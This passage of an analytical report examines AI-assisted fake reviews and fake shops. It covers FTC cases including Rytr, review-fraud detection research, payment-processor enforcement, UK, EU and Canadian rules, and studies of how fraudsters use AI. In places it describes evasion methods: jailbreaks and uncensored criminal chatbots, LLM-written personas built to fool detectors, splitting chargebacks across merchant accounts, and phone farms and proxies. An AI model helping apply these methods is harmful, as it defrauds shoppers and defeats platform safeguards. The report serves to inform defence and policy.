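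The best-documented use of the rule is the Premium Home Service case, which the Justice Department and Illinois filed in May 2026 after a referral from the FTC. Only one of the complaint's eight counts relies on the rule.

| Counts | Brought by | Allegation |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | United States | Pretending to be a local firm, and making false promises about technicians |
| III | United States | Fake reviews, under the general ban on deception |
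| IV | United States | Fake reviews, under the 2024 rule |
| V | United States | Getting customers' card and bank details by deception, under a 1999 financial privacy law |
| VI to VIII | Illinois | Breaches of state laws on consumer fraud, business names and deceptive trade |

Counts III and IV both concern fake reviews, but only Count IV depends on the rule, which took effect in October 2024. "Lance Smith" posted his 29 reviews around January 2024, so they can support Count III but not a fine under Count IV. The government alleges that the company continued to obtain fake reviews, but the reviews it dates and quotes are all from before October 2024. To win on Count IV, it will need to prove that the company obtained fake reviews after the rule took effect.

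The count about card details may matter more for the size of any fine, because the law behind it also allows fines and was in force throughout the alleged scheme, and the company allegedly took payment details from many customers. The government would not have to prove who wrote any particular review, because it alleges that agents also lied on the phone about who and where they were. The case is still pending.

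In October 2026 a federal court temporarily halted the activities of Digital Forensics at the FTC's request. The FTC (2026) accuses the firm of misleading victims of sextortion (blackmail over sexual images) into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks. Those claims would be deceptive even without fake reviews, so the case is poor evidence of how often the FTC uses its rule on fake reviews, unless the agency has also alleged a breach of that rule.

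### The case against Rytr

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with 43 templates for text such as emails, adverts and stories. From April 2021, well before ChatGPT, one of them generated testimonials and reviews. The user chose a language and tone, typed a few words and received up to three drafts. Unlimited use of all the templates cost $29 a month.

In its complaint against Rytr, the FTC described how the company's software added details that users had not supplied. One user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo" and received a draft that praised a shinier coat and reduced shedding. Another asked for a review of a roofing company and received one written as if by a roofer who had used the firm for more than two years.

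According to the company's records, 24 subscribers had each generated over 10,000 reviews, 114 over 1,000 and 630 over 100. If the larger groups include the smaller ones, these subscribers together generated at least 380,000 reviews. One generated more than 83,000 for packing and moving services. Another generated over 39,200 for "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, or about 74 cents per thousand reviews on the $29 plan.

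A third subscriber generated hundreds of reviews for named garage-door companies in 13 places, from Seattle to Port St. Lucie, Florida, and hundreds more for "this garage door repair company" and similar phrases. Premium Home Service allegedly invented garage-door firms in many cities, but neither complaint links the two cases.

These totals count drafts, so they overstate the number of usable reviews. Someone who generated three versions and used one would add three to the total. But even if only a third of the 83,000 were usable, that would be over 27,000 reviews of removal services, far more than one customer could honestly write. An agency might have been drafting them for real customers, but the software did not prompt users for details of those customers' experiences.

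The FTC announced its case against Rytr in September 2024, before the rule took effect, and made two claims under the general law. It argued that Rytr had given its users the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive people, and that selling an unlimited supply of invented reviews was unfair to consumers. It did not allege that anyone had posted any of the reviews. The FTC could have searched online for the several drafts that its complaint quotes in full, though users may have edited them before posting and platforms may have removed them.

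Rytr, which had already withdrawn the template, agreed to settle. The terms included a ban on selling any service dedicated to or promoted for writing reviews, and record-keeping duties for up to 20 years, but no fine (FTC, *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment*, 2024). The commissioners approved the settlement 3–2, with Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak voting against.

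The FTC (2024) finalized its order against Rytr that December after answering public comments. Consumer groups had asked it to make Rytr block requests that were clearly for bulk reviews, but it declined. It told technology industry critics that the case rested on its particular facts and that offering a review-writing service was not in itself illegal.

By December 2025 Ferguson was the FTC's chairman, and the White House, in its AI Action Plan, had told the agency to review past orders and, where appropriate, cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December, the day it sent the ten warning letters, the FTC withdrew the Rytr order with the company's consent. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the agency's first action under the plan.

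The FTC argued in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that the original complaint against Rytr had not described a breach of the law, so the ban protected nobody. The complaint did not show that Rytr knew of any misuse or that anyone had published the reviews. The law firm Fox Rothschild, in *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026), treats the withdrawal as a sign that the agency's enforcement priorities are changing.

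### Should toolmakers be liable?

The case for liability starts with the details the software added, such as a dog, a shinier coat or two years as a satisfied customer, which a pencil would not supply. Truth in Advertising (2024), the watchdog that investigated George's Caps, stressed that users did not have to enter anything about their own experience, so the result would almost certainly be false if they posted it. Consumer Reports (2024), a consumer organisation, argued that misleading reviews were the tool's likely use and that harm to shoppers was foreseeable. On this view, the FTC should be able to act before that harm occurs, especially when a single subscriber can generate 39,200 reviews in a month.

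Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, replied that the same reasoning would make the sellers of paper, typewriters and smartphones liable. He traced the "means and instrumentalities" doctrine to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing company that sold shops garments falsely labelled as wool. Those labels were lies when they left the factory, whereas a draft review becomes a lie only if a user posts it without correcting it. He also cited the Supreme Court's 1984 decision that Sony could sell Betamax video recorders, which people could use both lawfully and to infringe copyright.

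Holyoak defended the invented details, arguing that a dog owner who reads a draft about reduced shedding may realise that her pet is actually shedding more, and write a more useful review. That is plausible for one dog owner, but it does not explain why someone would need tens of thousands of drafts about removal firms. SIIA (2024), the software industry's trade association, worried more that the wider effect would be to discourage work across the AI industry.

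The two sides disagree less than their language suggests about what a toolmaker must know to be liable. Ferguson accepted that a toolmaker is liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that a particular customer will use its product to deceive. His example was a clock company that let another firm use its trademark, knew the firm was misleading buyers and did nothing. A log showing 83,000 reviews from one account seems a good reason to ask questions. The FTC alleged that Rytr had such records, but not that anyone there had looked at them or received a warning. A case could succeed even on Ferguson's test if a platform had told a toolmaker about a customer's fake reviews and the toolmaker had kept serving that customer.

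Holding toolmakers liable would probably do little to reduce the supply of fake reviews, however strong the legal argument. The Rytr order covered only services dedicated to or promoted for writing reviews. A general chatbot can write the same text, so Rytr's customers could have switched to one. An order broad enough to cover general chatbots would also affect the diner who wants help with his English. The knowledge test avoids some of this difficulty because it applies to particular customers whose behaviour reveals the fraud.

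### Sellers who are hard to find

The rule is a bigger threat to a business with a fixed address. A restaurant that needs two fake five-star reviews to display an extra half-star could gain $12,500 to $22,500 in annual revenue. Two violations carry a maximum fine of about $106,000. If the owner expected to pay the maximum when caught, a 12% to 21% chance of being caught would cancel out a year's extra revenue. His profit on that revenue would be much smaller, so a lower risk should deter him. He is also easy to find because he has a lease, a bank account and a sign with the business's name.

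A ghost store's owner may have no company, office or bank account in the United States. US law can apply to foreign sellers who deceive American shoppers, but the FTC must first identify them and then find money that an American court can reach. Premium Home Service was an easier target because it had a registered company, a Chicago office and an owner who signed for its bank accounts. Even so, the government filed its lawsuit 27 months after the FTC formally demanded information from the company, and a shop that closes and reopens under a new name every few months could be gone long before then.

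The rule may still affect anonymous sellers through people who are easier to identify. American brokers, advertising agencies and reputation managers can be liable for selling fake reviews, and an American business can be liable for buying them from a broker abroad. A foreign fake shop that writes its own reviews with a chatbot doesn't need any of these people, so cheap AI text could help it avoid the law as well as the broker's fee. The shop may still depend on advertisers and payment companies that the rule does not cover.

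## Which other defences work when the text looks genuine?

Defences can still work when the text looks genuine if they check for things a chatbot can't do, such as buying the product, passing a bank's checks or building up years of shopping history. Fraudsters could get round most of these defences before generative AI, usually by paying people, and AI does little to lower that cost. In published tests, the most useful clue is which accounts, devices and products are connected, information that a shopper can't see.

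### Proof of purchase

A review site can accept reviews only from people who bought the product. AI doesn't help a fraudster get around this rule, but reimbursing buyers does. Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers on Facebook had them buy the item and then refunded them through PayPal.

Proof of purchase works better against malicious reviews. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2024) reports that sellers in those groups bought only positive reviews. The paper suggests that attacks cost too much, because the attacker must pay the full price of a competitor's product and the competitor keeps the money. The suspicious one-star reviews that followed new OpenAI models appeared on Trustpilot, where people can post without a confirmed purchase.

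A strict verification rule would also block reviews from real customers, such as someone who received the product as a gift or paid a plumber in cash. Small traders without an online checkout would lose the most reviews. Trustpilot publishes both verified and unverified reviews and labels the verified ones. The label shows that a sale took place, but a shopper may wrongly take it to mean that the praise is sincere.

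### Connected accounts

He and colleagues looked for products whose sellers buy reviews, rather than judging each review. They linked products that shared a reviewer, as Alma Economics did in its estimate for the British government, because paid reviewers tend to review the same products. They did this for about 1,500 products from the Facebook groups and 2,714 competing products, then trained a model on 80% of them and tested it on the rest.

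| Information the model used | Review buyers it caught | Competitors it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reviewers | 80% | 16% |
| Ratings, timing and similar data | 75% | 14% |
| Wording of the reviews | 56% | 7% |
| Pictures | 34% | 21% |
| All of these | 83% | 12% |

The wording model wrongly flagged the fewest competitors but missed nearly half of the review buyers. It would probably miss more today, since sellers can ask a chatbot to vary the text. Shared reviewers would be harder to hide, because sellers would need to recruit new people for each product.

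A platform that banned every seller the full model flagged would punish many honest ones. If one product in 20 had bought reviews, the model would flag about 42 products with bought reviews and 113 honest ones out of every 1,000. The real error rate may be lower, because some of the competitors counted as honest may have bought reviews elsewhere. Bans would also tempt sellers to buy fake reviews for a rival to get it removed. He and colleagues therefore suggest moving suspected products down the search results, which removes the reward for cheating. An honest seller would still lose sales, but a platform can reverse a lower ranking more easily than a ban.

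*JARVIS* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese retailer JD.com that combines more kinds of information. When a review looks suspicious, the software finds the 25 recent reviews whose text and pictures most resemble it. It then adds the accounts, devices, internet addresses and products linked to those reviews, along with other connected reviews from around the same time. A language model examines this information and gives a verdict with reasons. The system acts on high-risk cases automatically and sends medium-risk ones to staff.

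On a test set drawn from 300,000 reviews, 98.8% of the reviews JD.com's new system flagged were fake, and it caught 90.1% of the fakes. The figures for the previous system were 95.3% and 83.0%. In a live trial, the new system caught 27% more fakes and cut the time staff spent checking by 75%. Most of the researchers work for JD.com, and the scores depend on the company's own labels for what is fake.

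The researchers also found that removing accounts, devices, internet addresses and products from the evidence hurt the results more than removing similar reviews. This is encouraging because a fraudster can easily reword a review with a chatbot, but needs new accounts and devices to break the other links. Shared internet addresses can mislead, since students in one hall of residence may share one, so they are safer as one piece of evidence among several than as the sole grounds for deleting a review.

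### When the accounts look genuine too

AI can help make an account look normal. One published attack uses a language model to invent a person, write 10 to 20 reviews of ordinary products in that person's voice and then give the promoted product top marks. In *TH-GNN*, Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026) tested a detector against this attack and four older ones by adding fake profiles to existing collections of reviews and ratings. The detector combines the text with data on who reviewed what and the gaps between each user's reviews.

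Against the language-model profiles, the detector achieved an F1 score of 82.5%, a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 71.6% for the best text-only detector. The first detector wrongly flagged fewer than 4.5% of genuine users. The hardest test had only five fake profiles for every 1,000 genuine ones. At that ratio, a detector that wrongly flagged 4.5% of genuine users would flag 45 of them to catch at most five fakes. A platform would need a far lower error rate before it could safely close accounts automatically.

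The detector also looks for bursts of activity, which a patient fraudster can avoid. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks* that organised groups already review a product at different times and coordinate in private chats that the shopping site can't see. Their own detector correctly classified 89.8% of cases in data from Amazon and 88.3% in data from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media and shopping platform.

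New products and newly invented businesses are hard to judge because they have few reviews, and their reviewers may have nothing else in common. Levine Heating and Cooling, one of the fake firms in the Premium Home Service case, had only 14 reviews. But an operator who needs reviews for thousands of firms is likely to reuse accounts. For example, the account "Lance Smith" praised 29 electrical contractors, a link that a platform could have found without reading the reviews.

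### Checking the business

A platform can ask a business for identity documents, look it up in an official register or send a code by post to its address. Generative AI might help someone forge a document or a photograph of a shopfront, but it can't add a company to the register or collect a letter sent to someone else's address.

These checks establish that someone is answerable for the business, not that the business is honest. A fraudster can register a real company that does nothing, or pay someone else to be its owner. Verification also needs to cover later changes. The customer who thought he was calling Arney Plumbing found a genuine business at a genuine address, but with someone else's phone number.

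Honest traders can fail simple checks too. Avery & Rose, the supposed boutique with more than 2,500 adverts, was not in the UK's register of companies, but sole traders who have never formed a company aren't in it either. Someone who sells from home may not want strangers to know their address. A platform can reduce the problem by accepting several kinds of evidence and keeping some of it private, although private details don't help a buyer who wants to trace the seller.

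### The age of a web address

Fraudsters tend to use web addresses soon after registering them. In *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains*, Mashood and Nabeel (2026) collected 1.52 million addresses that at least five security scanners had marked as malicious. The addresses covered all kinds of online crime, not just fake shops. Among those that attackers seemed to have registered themselves, the median age at first detection was 60 days, and 30% were no more than a week old. *LOKI* (2025), a system for finding scam websites, uses an address's age, how soon it expires and whether the owner's name is hidden.

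Fraudsters can't use AI to make a web address older, but they can buy an old one. *BogusBazaar* (Marx, 2024) found that the fake-shop network of that name often used expired addresses that still had a good reputation with Google. Mashood and Nabeel would probably have missed many such addresses, because they assumed that any address at least three years old belonged to a legitimate site that criminals had hacked. Even so, a tenth of the addresses they attributed to attackers were more than 13 months old.

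An age limit would be unfair to honest new businesses, so it may be better to act when someone registers the addresses. Four registrars, the companies that sell web addresses, accounted for over 36% of the attackers' addresses. About 78% of the addresses were in a batch of at least five registered with the same registrar on the same day. Some small batches could be coincidence at a busy registrar, but the largest contained 2,168 addresses. A limit on bulk purchases would rarely affect a family business that needs one address.

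Rules and prices for registering domains seem to affect abuse, though fraudsters could move to another of the thousands of registrars. *INFERMAL* (2025), a study of maliciously registered domains, used a statistical model and found that restrictions on who could register a domain were associated with less abuse, and discounts with more. Checking the buyer's email address or phone number made no clear difference.

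### Suing brokers and policing site builders

Amazon's lawsuits against thousands of Facebook group administrators have not ended the trade in reviews. Many brokers are abroad, and a new administrator can replace one who leaves.

Amazon pursues the people who write fake reviews when it should target the sellers who pay for them, according to He and colleagues. Sellers start the exchange, and they have stock, an account and a sales ranking to lose. Cases against brokers can still help if the broker's records identify the clients. Singapore's regulator alleges that one man sold fake reviews to about 100 businesses, so one case could lead to all of them.

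A platform that finds and closes the accounts brokers use also attacks the part of their service that AI can't replace.

Checks by AI site builders, such as Lovable's screening of requests and published sites, should work best against sites that copy a known brand. A request for a page with the UPS logo and a card form looks suspicious, but a request for a boutique website with a retirement sale looks much the same whether the owner is real or invented.

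A fraudster rejected by one builder can also try another or use an ordinary shop template. The controls are still worth having because they take away free hosting and place little burden on honest customers. They are likely to reduce phishing more than they reduce ghost stores.

### Cutting off the card payments

Most shops reach the card networks through a payment processor, a company that handles card transactions on a bank's behalf. The FTC pursues these companies partly because American courts can't reach many foreign sellers. The *Joint Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson and Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (September 2026) concedes that civil lawsuits do little to deter distant scammers, and describes processors as gatekeepers.

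Card networks require processors to check who a merchant is, where it operates, what it sells and whether the networks have excluded it before. Processors must also monitor the chargeback rate, the share of a merchant's transactions that buyers dispute. AI might help a fraudster write a plausible website for the initial check, but buyers can still dispute charges when nothing arrives.

A dishonest merchant can hide its disputes by spreading sales over several accounts, a practice called load balancing. In a hypothetical example, a network investigates an account only if it has at least 100 disputes a month and a dispute rate above 1%. A shop with 300 disputes a month could avoid investigation by dividing its sales evenly among four accounts, leaving each with 75 disputes.

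The FTC's case against Humboldt Merchant Services shows how many accounts such schemes can use. According to the FTC's *Humboldt Merchant Services*, the company processed payments for more than 1,000 shell companies fronting for firms that billed people without permission. Payments Dive, a trade news site, reports that about $100 million passed through the accounts between 2021 and 2023, an average of less than $100,000 each. Humboldt agreed to pay $12 million without admitting wrongdoing and said the events took place under its former leadership.

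The settlement also bars Humboldt from serving online shops whose only business address is a third-party mailbox. Many ghost stores could fail that test, but so could a home-based seller who uses a mailbox for privacy. That seller could pass by giving the processor a home address without publishing it.

A few days earlier, the FTC had settled with Nuvei, a Canadian processor. The FTC alleged that Nuvei handled more than $30 million for one fake technical-support business between 2017 and 2023. Nuvei agreed to pay $4.85 million and to investigate clients with high chargeback rates. In May, a court had imposed $6.5 million in sanctions on another processor and two of its executives for violating a 2015 order, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Obtains $6.5 Million Contempt Sanction Against Payment Processor* (2026).

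These sums are small next to the payments the companies handled, but a processor keeps only a fee. At an assumed fee of 5%, Humboldt would have earned $5 million on the $100 million, less than half of what it agreed to pay. The same checks apply to fake shops, though none of the three cases was mainly about them.

Ferguson and Meador warn that if payment processors were liable for every fraudulent client, they would accept only long-established merchants. They want a processor to be liable only if it knew of the fraud, should have known or deliberately avoided finding out. Ferguson takes a similar view of when a toolmaker should be liable for fake reviews, but the standard is easier to apply to processors because card-network rules already require them to monitor their clients.

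Fraudsters can also replace a payment account without rebuilding the shop. SOCRadar, a security company, reports that BogusBazaar could quickly change its payment pages without changing its storefronts. But the network still needed an account to receive each payment, and Recorded Future's figures suggest that merchant accounts are scarcer than shops.

### Getting the money back

A buyer can ask the bank that issued the card for a chargeback, which reverses the payment. The claim doesn't depend on how convincing the shop was or who wrote its reviews. The case is simple if nothing arrived. It is harder if a ghost store sends a poor-quality blouse, because the seller can show that a parcel arrived and offer a refund if the buyer posts it back to China.

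Chargebacks don't protect people who pay by bank transfer, and fraudsters can steer buyers towards methods without that protection. The size of the loss also affects whether people file a dispute. BogusBazaar's orders came to $50 million, according to Marx, or about $50 each. Someone who has lost $50 may decide the paperwork isn't worth it, and then the payment processor doesn't receive a dispute.

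This remedy can cost an honest small seller both the goods and the payment when a customer falsely claims that a parcel never came. Tracked delivery gives the seller evidence to contest the claim, but its cost matters more on a $15 order than on a $150 one.

### Laws that make platforms responsible

The US rule mostly exempts sites that only host other people's reviews. British and EU law impose duties on these sites, and a Canadian think tank wants its government to do the same.

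| Place | What platforms must do, or would have to do | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fake reviews | 10% of worldwide turnover |
| European Union, reviews | Explain whether and how they check that reviews come from real customers | At least 4% of turnover in the affected countries, for widespread cross-border breaches |
| European Union, marketplaces | Collect and check traders' identity details | 6% of worldwide turnover |
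| Canada (proposal) | Detect and report fake reviews, and penalise those behind them | Not yet specified |

#### The United Kingdom

Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned fake reviews and paid reviews that don't disclose the payment. The ban covers text written by a person or a model, because the test is whether the review reflects a genuine experience. The Act also requires businesses that publish reviews to take "such reasonable and proportionate steps as are necessary" against fakes, as RPC's *CMA launches 5 x investigations into fake and misleading review practices* (2026) explains. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can decide that a business has broken the law and fine it without going to court.

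In March 2026 the CMA opened its first five review cases under the Act and described them in *Fake and misleading reviews*. The cases are at an early stage, and the CMA has not concluded that anyone broke the law.

| Company | What the CMA is investigating |
|---|---|
| Autotrader, a car-sales site, and Feefo, which moderated its reviews | Whether they left out some one-star reviews |
| Dignity, a funeral company | Whether it asked staff to write positive reviews |
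| Just Eat, a food-delivery platform | Whether its system inflated star ratings |
| Pasta Evangelists, a pasta company | Whether it offered undisclosed discounts for five-star reviews |

All five are established companies with names and addresses, and none of the allegations depends on AI. Cochrane (2026) reported in *Direct consumer enforcement* in October that the investigations were still under way. The CMA had imposed over £11.8 million in fines under its new powers since April, but none in these cases.

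The CMA's less formal work has brought quicker results. Amazon and Google promised the regulator that they would improve how they find and remove fake reviews and penalise repeat offenders. The CMA also examined more than 100 businesses that publish reviews and wrote to 54 of them, of which 90% made changes. This shows that identifiable businesses respond to the regulator, but it doesn't show whether shoppers now see fewer fake reviews.

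A platform worried about fines might delete any review that looked doubtful, including honest complaints. But HSF Kramer's *CMA launches first investigations into fake and misleading reviews* (2026) quotes CMA guidance that a trader may break British law if it suppresses "genuine negative or positive reviews". A small site therefore has to avoid both publishing fake reviews and removing genuine ones, which could be expensive. Its precautions only have to be proportionate, so it should be able to do less than Amazon.

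#### The European Union

EU law has banned fake reviews since 2022. A business that claims its reviews come from real customers must take reasonable steps to check. These rules apply to ordinary traders as well as platforms.

The Digital Services Act adds identity checks for sellers on online marketplaces. A marketplace must obtain each trader's name, address, contact details, identity document, payment account details and any company registration number. It must make its best efforts to check that this information is reliable, and it must show some of it to buyers. The law exempts small marketplaces, which limits compliance costs, but fraudsters could move to them.

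The larger gap is that marketplace checks do not cover a ghost store that sells through its own website. Stricter checks could push some sellers towards separate shops, although they would then have to pay to attract visitors. The European Commission has proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would give it direct enforcement powers and allow fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, according to TrustList's *EU proposes Digital Fairness Act on dark patterns and subscriptions*. The proposal mainly targets manipulative website designs and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

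#### Canada

In proposals the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project published in October 2026, Osborne calls for new federal legislation to make review platforms detect and report fake reviews, suspend the businesses involved, lower them in search results and warn shoppers. Social media companies would have to penalise people who run review-trading groups, block more search terms and check their advertisers more carefully. She also asks platforms to try review systems that give sellers less reason to cheat.

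Blocking search terms would probably help least, because sellers in the Facebook groups learned to write "r*fund" when Facebook looked for telltale words. Checks on advertisers look more promising, since a fake shop needs visitors and has to pay for most of them. These checks would also delay honest new shops, so a platform might allow small campaigns at first and ask for more proof as spending rises. A fraudster could open many small advertising accounts to get around this, and the platform would have to look for links between them, much as JD.com does with reviewers.

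Osborne doubts that platforms will do enough voluntarily. Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews on its site, and has made no finding against the company. Amazon can earn fees from sales that fake reviews bring in, but it also spends money blocking them and loses if shoppers stop trusting its ratings. A legal duty would matter most where the fees outweigh the loss of trust.

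## What do fraudsters use AI for?

Fraudsters mainly use AI to write, translate and illustrate material for schemes that predate it. They still have to find accounts, victims and ways to move money, which the better defences check. The evidence comes from researchers who read underground forums and from AI companies that look for misuse of their own products. Fake shops and reviews come up only occasionally in either source, so the closest parallels are often spam websites, romance scams and fake investment firms.

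### Reading the forums

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts and chat messages from the cybercrime underground for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt". They kept the discussion threads that began after October 2022, which left 97,895 threads up to December 2025.

The researchers closely analysed 3,203 of these discussions. They picked 300 at random and another 300 from across the topics that a computer program found in the collection. A language model picked the other 2,603 by searching for discussions about coding with AI. One researcher also read more than 20,000 others.

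The language model's choices were mostly relevant, but nearly all were about coding. The other samples showed that forum users more often used AI for other things, so a study that relied on the language model alone would have missed some of the uses that matter most for consumer fraud.

### Two possible futures

Hughes and colleagues set out two scenarios for how AI might change cybercrime. In one, the "Stand-Alone Complex", AI agents run most of a criminal business, so one person could buy a "crime-gang-in-a-box" and live off the income. For a fake shop, a program would open the site, buy the adverts, answer the customers and move the money.

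In "vibercrime", criminals use AI for coding and routine tasks, but their businesses stay much the same. The name plays on "vibe coding", which means describing a program to a language model and accepting the code with little thought about its structure. AI might also let more beginners into cybercrime, who would sell poor products that run on code they don't understand.

The researchers found traces of both, but on a much smaller scale. Up to the end of 2025, the people who got good results from AI usually already knew how to program. They used it instead of looking up error messages or consulting cheat sheets, often for an ordinary job or a hobby project. Beginners did not know what to ask for, or which part had failed when the code broke. They were better off with ready-made scripts, which other forum users sold or gave away.

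Chatbots marketed to criminals did not help beginners much either. Sellers advertised products such as WormGPT as having no safety rules, and many forum users asked for free access. But the researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had learned to build working tools with them. The apparent developers of one such product admitted it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT. Interest in these products fell from early 2024, and users turned to "jailbreaks", prompts that get an ordinary chatbot to ignore its rules. By late 2024, jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week.

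Hughes and colleagues concede that people who have found a profitable method may keep quiet about it, but argue that if AI were helping many beginners, people would be selling guides and tools for it. That argument is fairly strong, because users of the same forums did share many methods for the uses where AI worked, such as producing spam websites.

The finding is about coding and hacking, and a fake shop needs little of either. But it probably applies to fake shops too, because an operator with a shop template is in the same position as a beginner with a working script.

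### Spam websites and other small earners

The schemes discussed on forums that most resemble fake shops are those for earning "passive income". Typically, someone builds websites, pushes them up Google's rankings and earns money from the adverts on them. Each site earns very little, so the operator needs a lot of them. From 2024 onwards, forum users complained that their income was falling because people were asking chatbots or reading Google's AI summaries instead of visiting websites. Many responded by using language models to fill even more pages, mostly on the same pre-made templates.

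One user recommended copying local doctors' details from existing directories and having a language model rewrite each entry in sentences. The user explained that Google would penalise the bare list as "thin content", but the rewritten version would look like hundreds of informative pages. A fraudster could use the same method to describe thousands of plumbers who don't exist.

These methods still took work. One user wrote each paragraph first and asked ChatGPT only to expand it, hoping that Google would not lower the site's ranking. A guide to selling ebooks told readers to paste ChatGPT's chapters into Google Docs, add graphics and edit the text until it sounded human. Schemes like these often earned a few hundred dollars a week. None of the forum posts that Hughes and colleagues quote is about fake shops or customer reviews, but those involve similar work and rewards.

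Some users tried to get chatbots to mention their brands, mainly by putting the names into discussions on Reddit and Quora. One claimed to control over 30% of the sources that ChatGPT used on a niche subject, but had gained no visitors from it. Others may have had more success since. TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reported in June that the scam-checking service Ask Silver had found fake shopping sites in ChatGPT's answers.

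### Accounts that look human

Forum users put a lot of effort into making automated social media accounts look as if people ran them. They advised beginners to run an account by hand at first, then add automation gradually, with random delays and a mobile internet connection. Language models help by varying what the accounts post. The operator still has to manage the accounts and replace any that the platform bans.

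In 2026 people talked much more about phone farms, which are collections of real phones that make one operator look like many users. They also discussed residential proxies, which send traffic through home internet connections. Both can get around checks on devices and internet addresses, such as those JD.com uses to find fake reviewers. Hughes and colleagues think AI has made phone farms more popular, but the operator still has to buy the phones.

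Romance scammers also discussed using AI to pass identity checks when they opened fake accounts on large social media sites. This is one of the few signs that AI might help fraudsters get accounts as well as write posts. If this worked reliably, it would weaken one of the more useful defences against fake reviews, but the researchers give no success rate.

The same communities used AI to write messages to victims, generate pictures and clone voices. One seller of sexual content claimed to reply to customers in a cloned voice and to make live video calls with a false face. Others doubted that newcomers could earn much this way. In a 2023 discussion of a successful AI-generated influencer, one user predicted that 4,995 of 5,000 imitators would fail. The company behind the influencer had money for advertising and many fake followers, which an imitator would lack.

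### What changed in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026. From January, forum users adopted Claude for coding in large numbers, around the same time as the software industry. Beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful out of it. Others announced that they had finished a project with AI, then complained that they could not make money from it. Some users supplemented their fraud income with low-paid manual work.

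AI agents were mostly doing dull administrative jobs and running bots. Demand also grew for services that remove the watermarks AI companies add to generated images. Ghost stores with invented owners could use these services, as could shops selling products that do not exist.

The update is less reliable on uses other than coding. A language model picked 548 of the update's 575 threads, or 95%, compared with 81% of the original sample. The researchers say this method overrepresents coding. The update is therefore good evidence that coding with AI had spread, but it could easily have missed a change in how people fake shops or reviews.

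### Who mentions AI on Dread

Sundriyal and colleagues studied Dread, a Reddit-like forum on the anonymity network Tor. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine fraud communities, written between February 2018 and January 2026. They sorted the communities into six stages of fraud and searched for 32 AI-related terms, from "ChatGPT" to "deepfake".

| Stage | What members discuss | Posts and comments | AI mentions | Share mentioning AI |
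|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking tools and infrastructure | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Acquisition | Stolen card details and other data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Methods of fraud, including refund scams | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Forged documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Attacks on banks and their customers | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction | Laundering and cashing out | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

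Members mention AI mainly in the first three stages, where they mostly share knowledge. The researchers put these stages' share of AI mentions at 86%, but their own counts give 97%. Only 8 of the 1,102 mentions are in the last two stages, in which fraudsters take and launder the money.

Those two stages are small, so they would have few mentions of AI in any case. If members mentioned AI equally often everywhere, the two stages would have about 52 mentions. Excluding the hacking community, which raises the average a lot, lowers that to about 24. The actual count of eight is still well below 24, so the gap is real but smaller than it looks from the raw counts.

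The pattern fits the other evidence that AI does little to help fraudsters get paid. But Sundriyal and colleagues point out that these members may not discuss their tools on a semi-public forum, or may take up AI later. Mentions are also a poor measure of use, because they include people who only ask whether ChatGPT is any good and leave out people who use it without naming it.

Mentions of AI became about 20 times as frequent after ChatGPT's release. Some increase was inevitable, because many of the search terms are names of products that did not exist before then. In the communities that trade stolen card data, posts about AI received a median of eight comments, compared with four for other posts. In the hacking community, posts about AI received no more comments than other posts. The researchers take this to mean that AI attracts attention where it is still a novelty.

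None of the nine communities is for people who run fake shops or sell reviews. The brokers in earlier cases recruited through Facebook and Telegram, where they could reach ordinary shoppers, and had little reason to use a hidden forum. The lack of discussion about reviews on Dread is therefore weak evidence that brokers don't use AI. The man accused in Singapore allegedly did use it.

### What the AI companies see

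AI companies can see what their users ask for, which is more direct evidence of actual use than forum talk. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reported that every scam operation the company had banned that year used AI mainly to work faster and on a larger scale. Most requests were for simple jobs such as translation. The operations came from places including Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, and many were much larger than a typical ghost store.

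Some fraudsters faked a business's credibility much as a ghost store does. One group, probably in Cambodia, had ChatGPT write detailed biographies for the staff of nonexistent trading firms. Another invited Americans to WhatsApp groups in which about six accounts discussed their investments. One account played the expert, and the others played investors with varying degrees of confidence. This worked like a page of fake testimonials, except that the target saw the messages appear live. The scammers had translated the whole conversation from Chinese in a single block.

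Fake law firms resemble false business listings. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to promote at least six such firms, which offered to recover money for fraud victims. The scammers generated bar association membership cards and lawyers' registration records, and sometimes used the same invented lawyer at several firms. The firms' street addresses did not seem to exist, and OpenAI found no evidence that any firm had a licence. Victims could have discovered the fraud by checking the official register.

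The same report covers the most automated case, a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia. Its adverts led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. The agency's platform showed a stream of AI-generated messages congratulating clients who did not exist. The operation still had separate teams for finding targets, receiving them and supervising staff, and it paid for its adverts. OpenAI concluded that how a scam reaches people plays a significant role in whether it succeeds, regardless of how much AI it uses.

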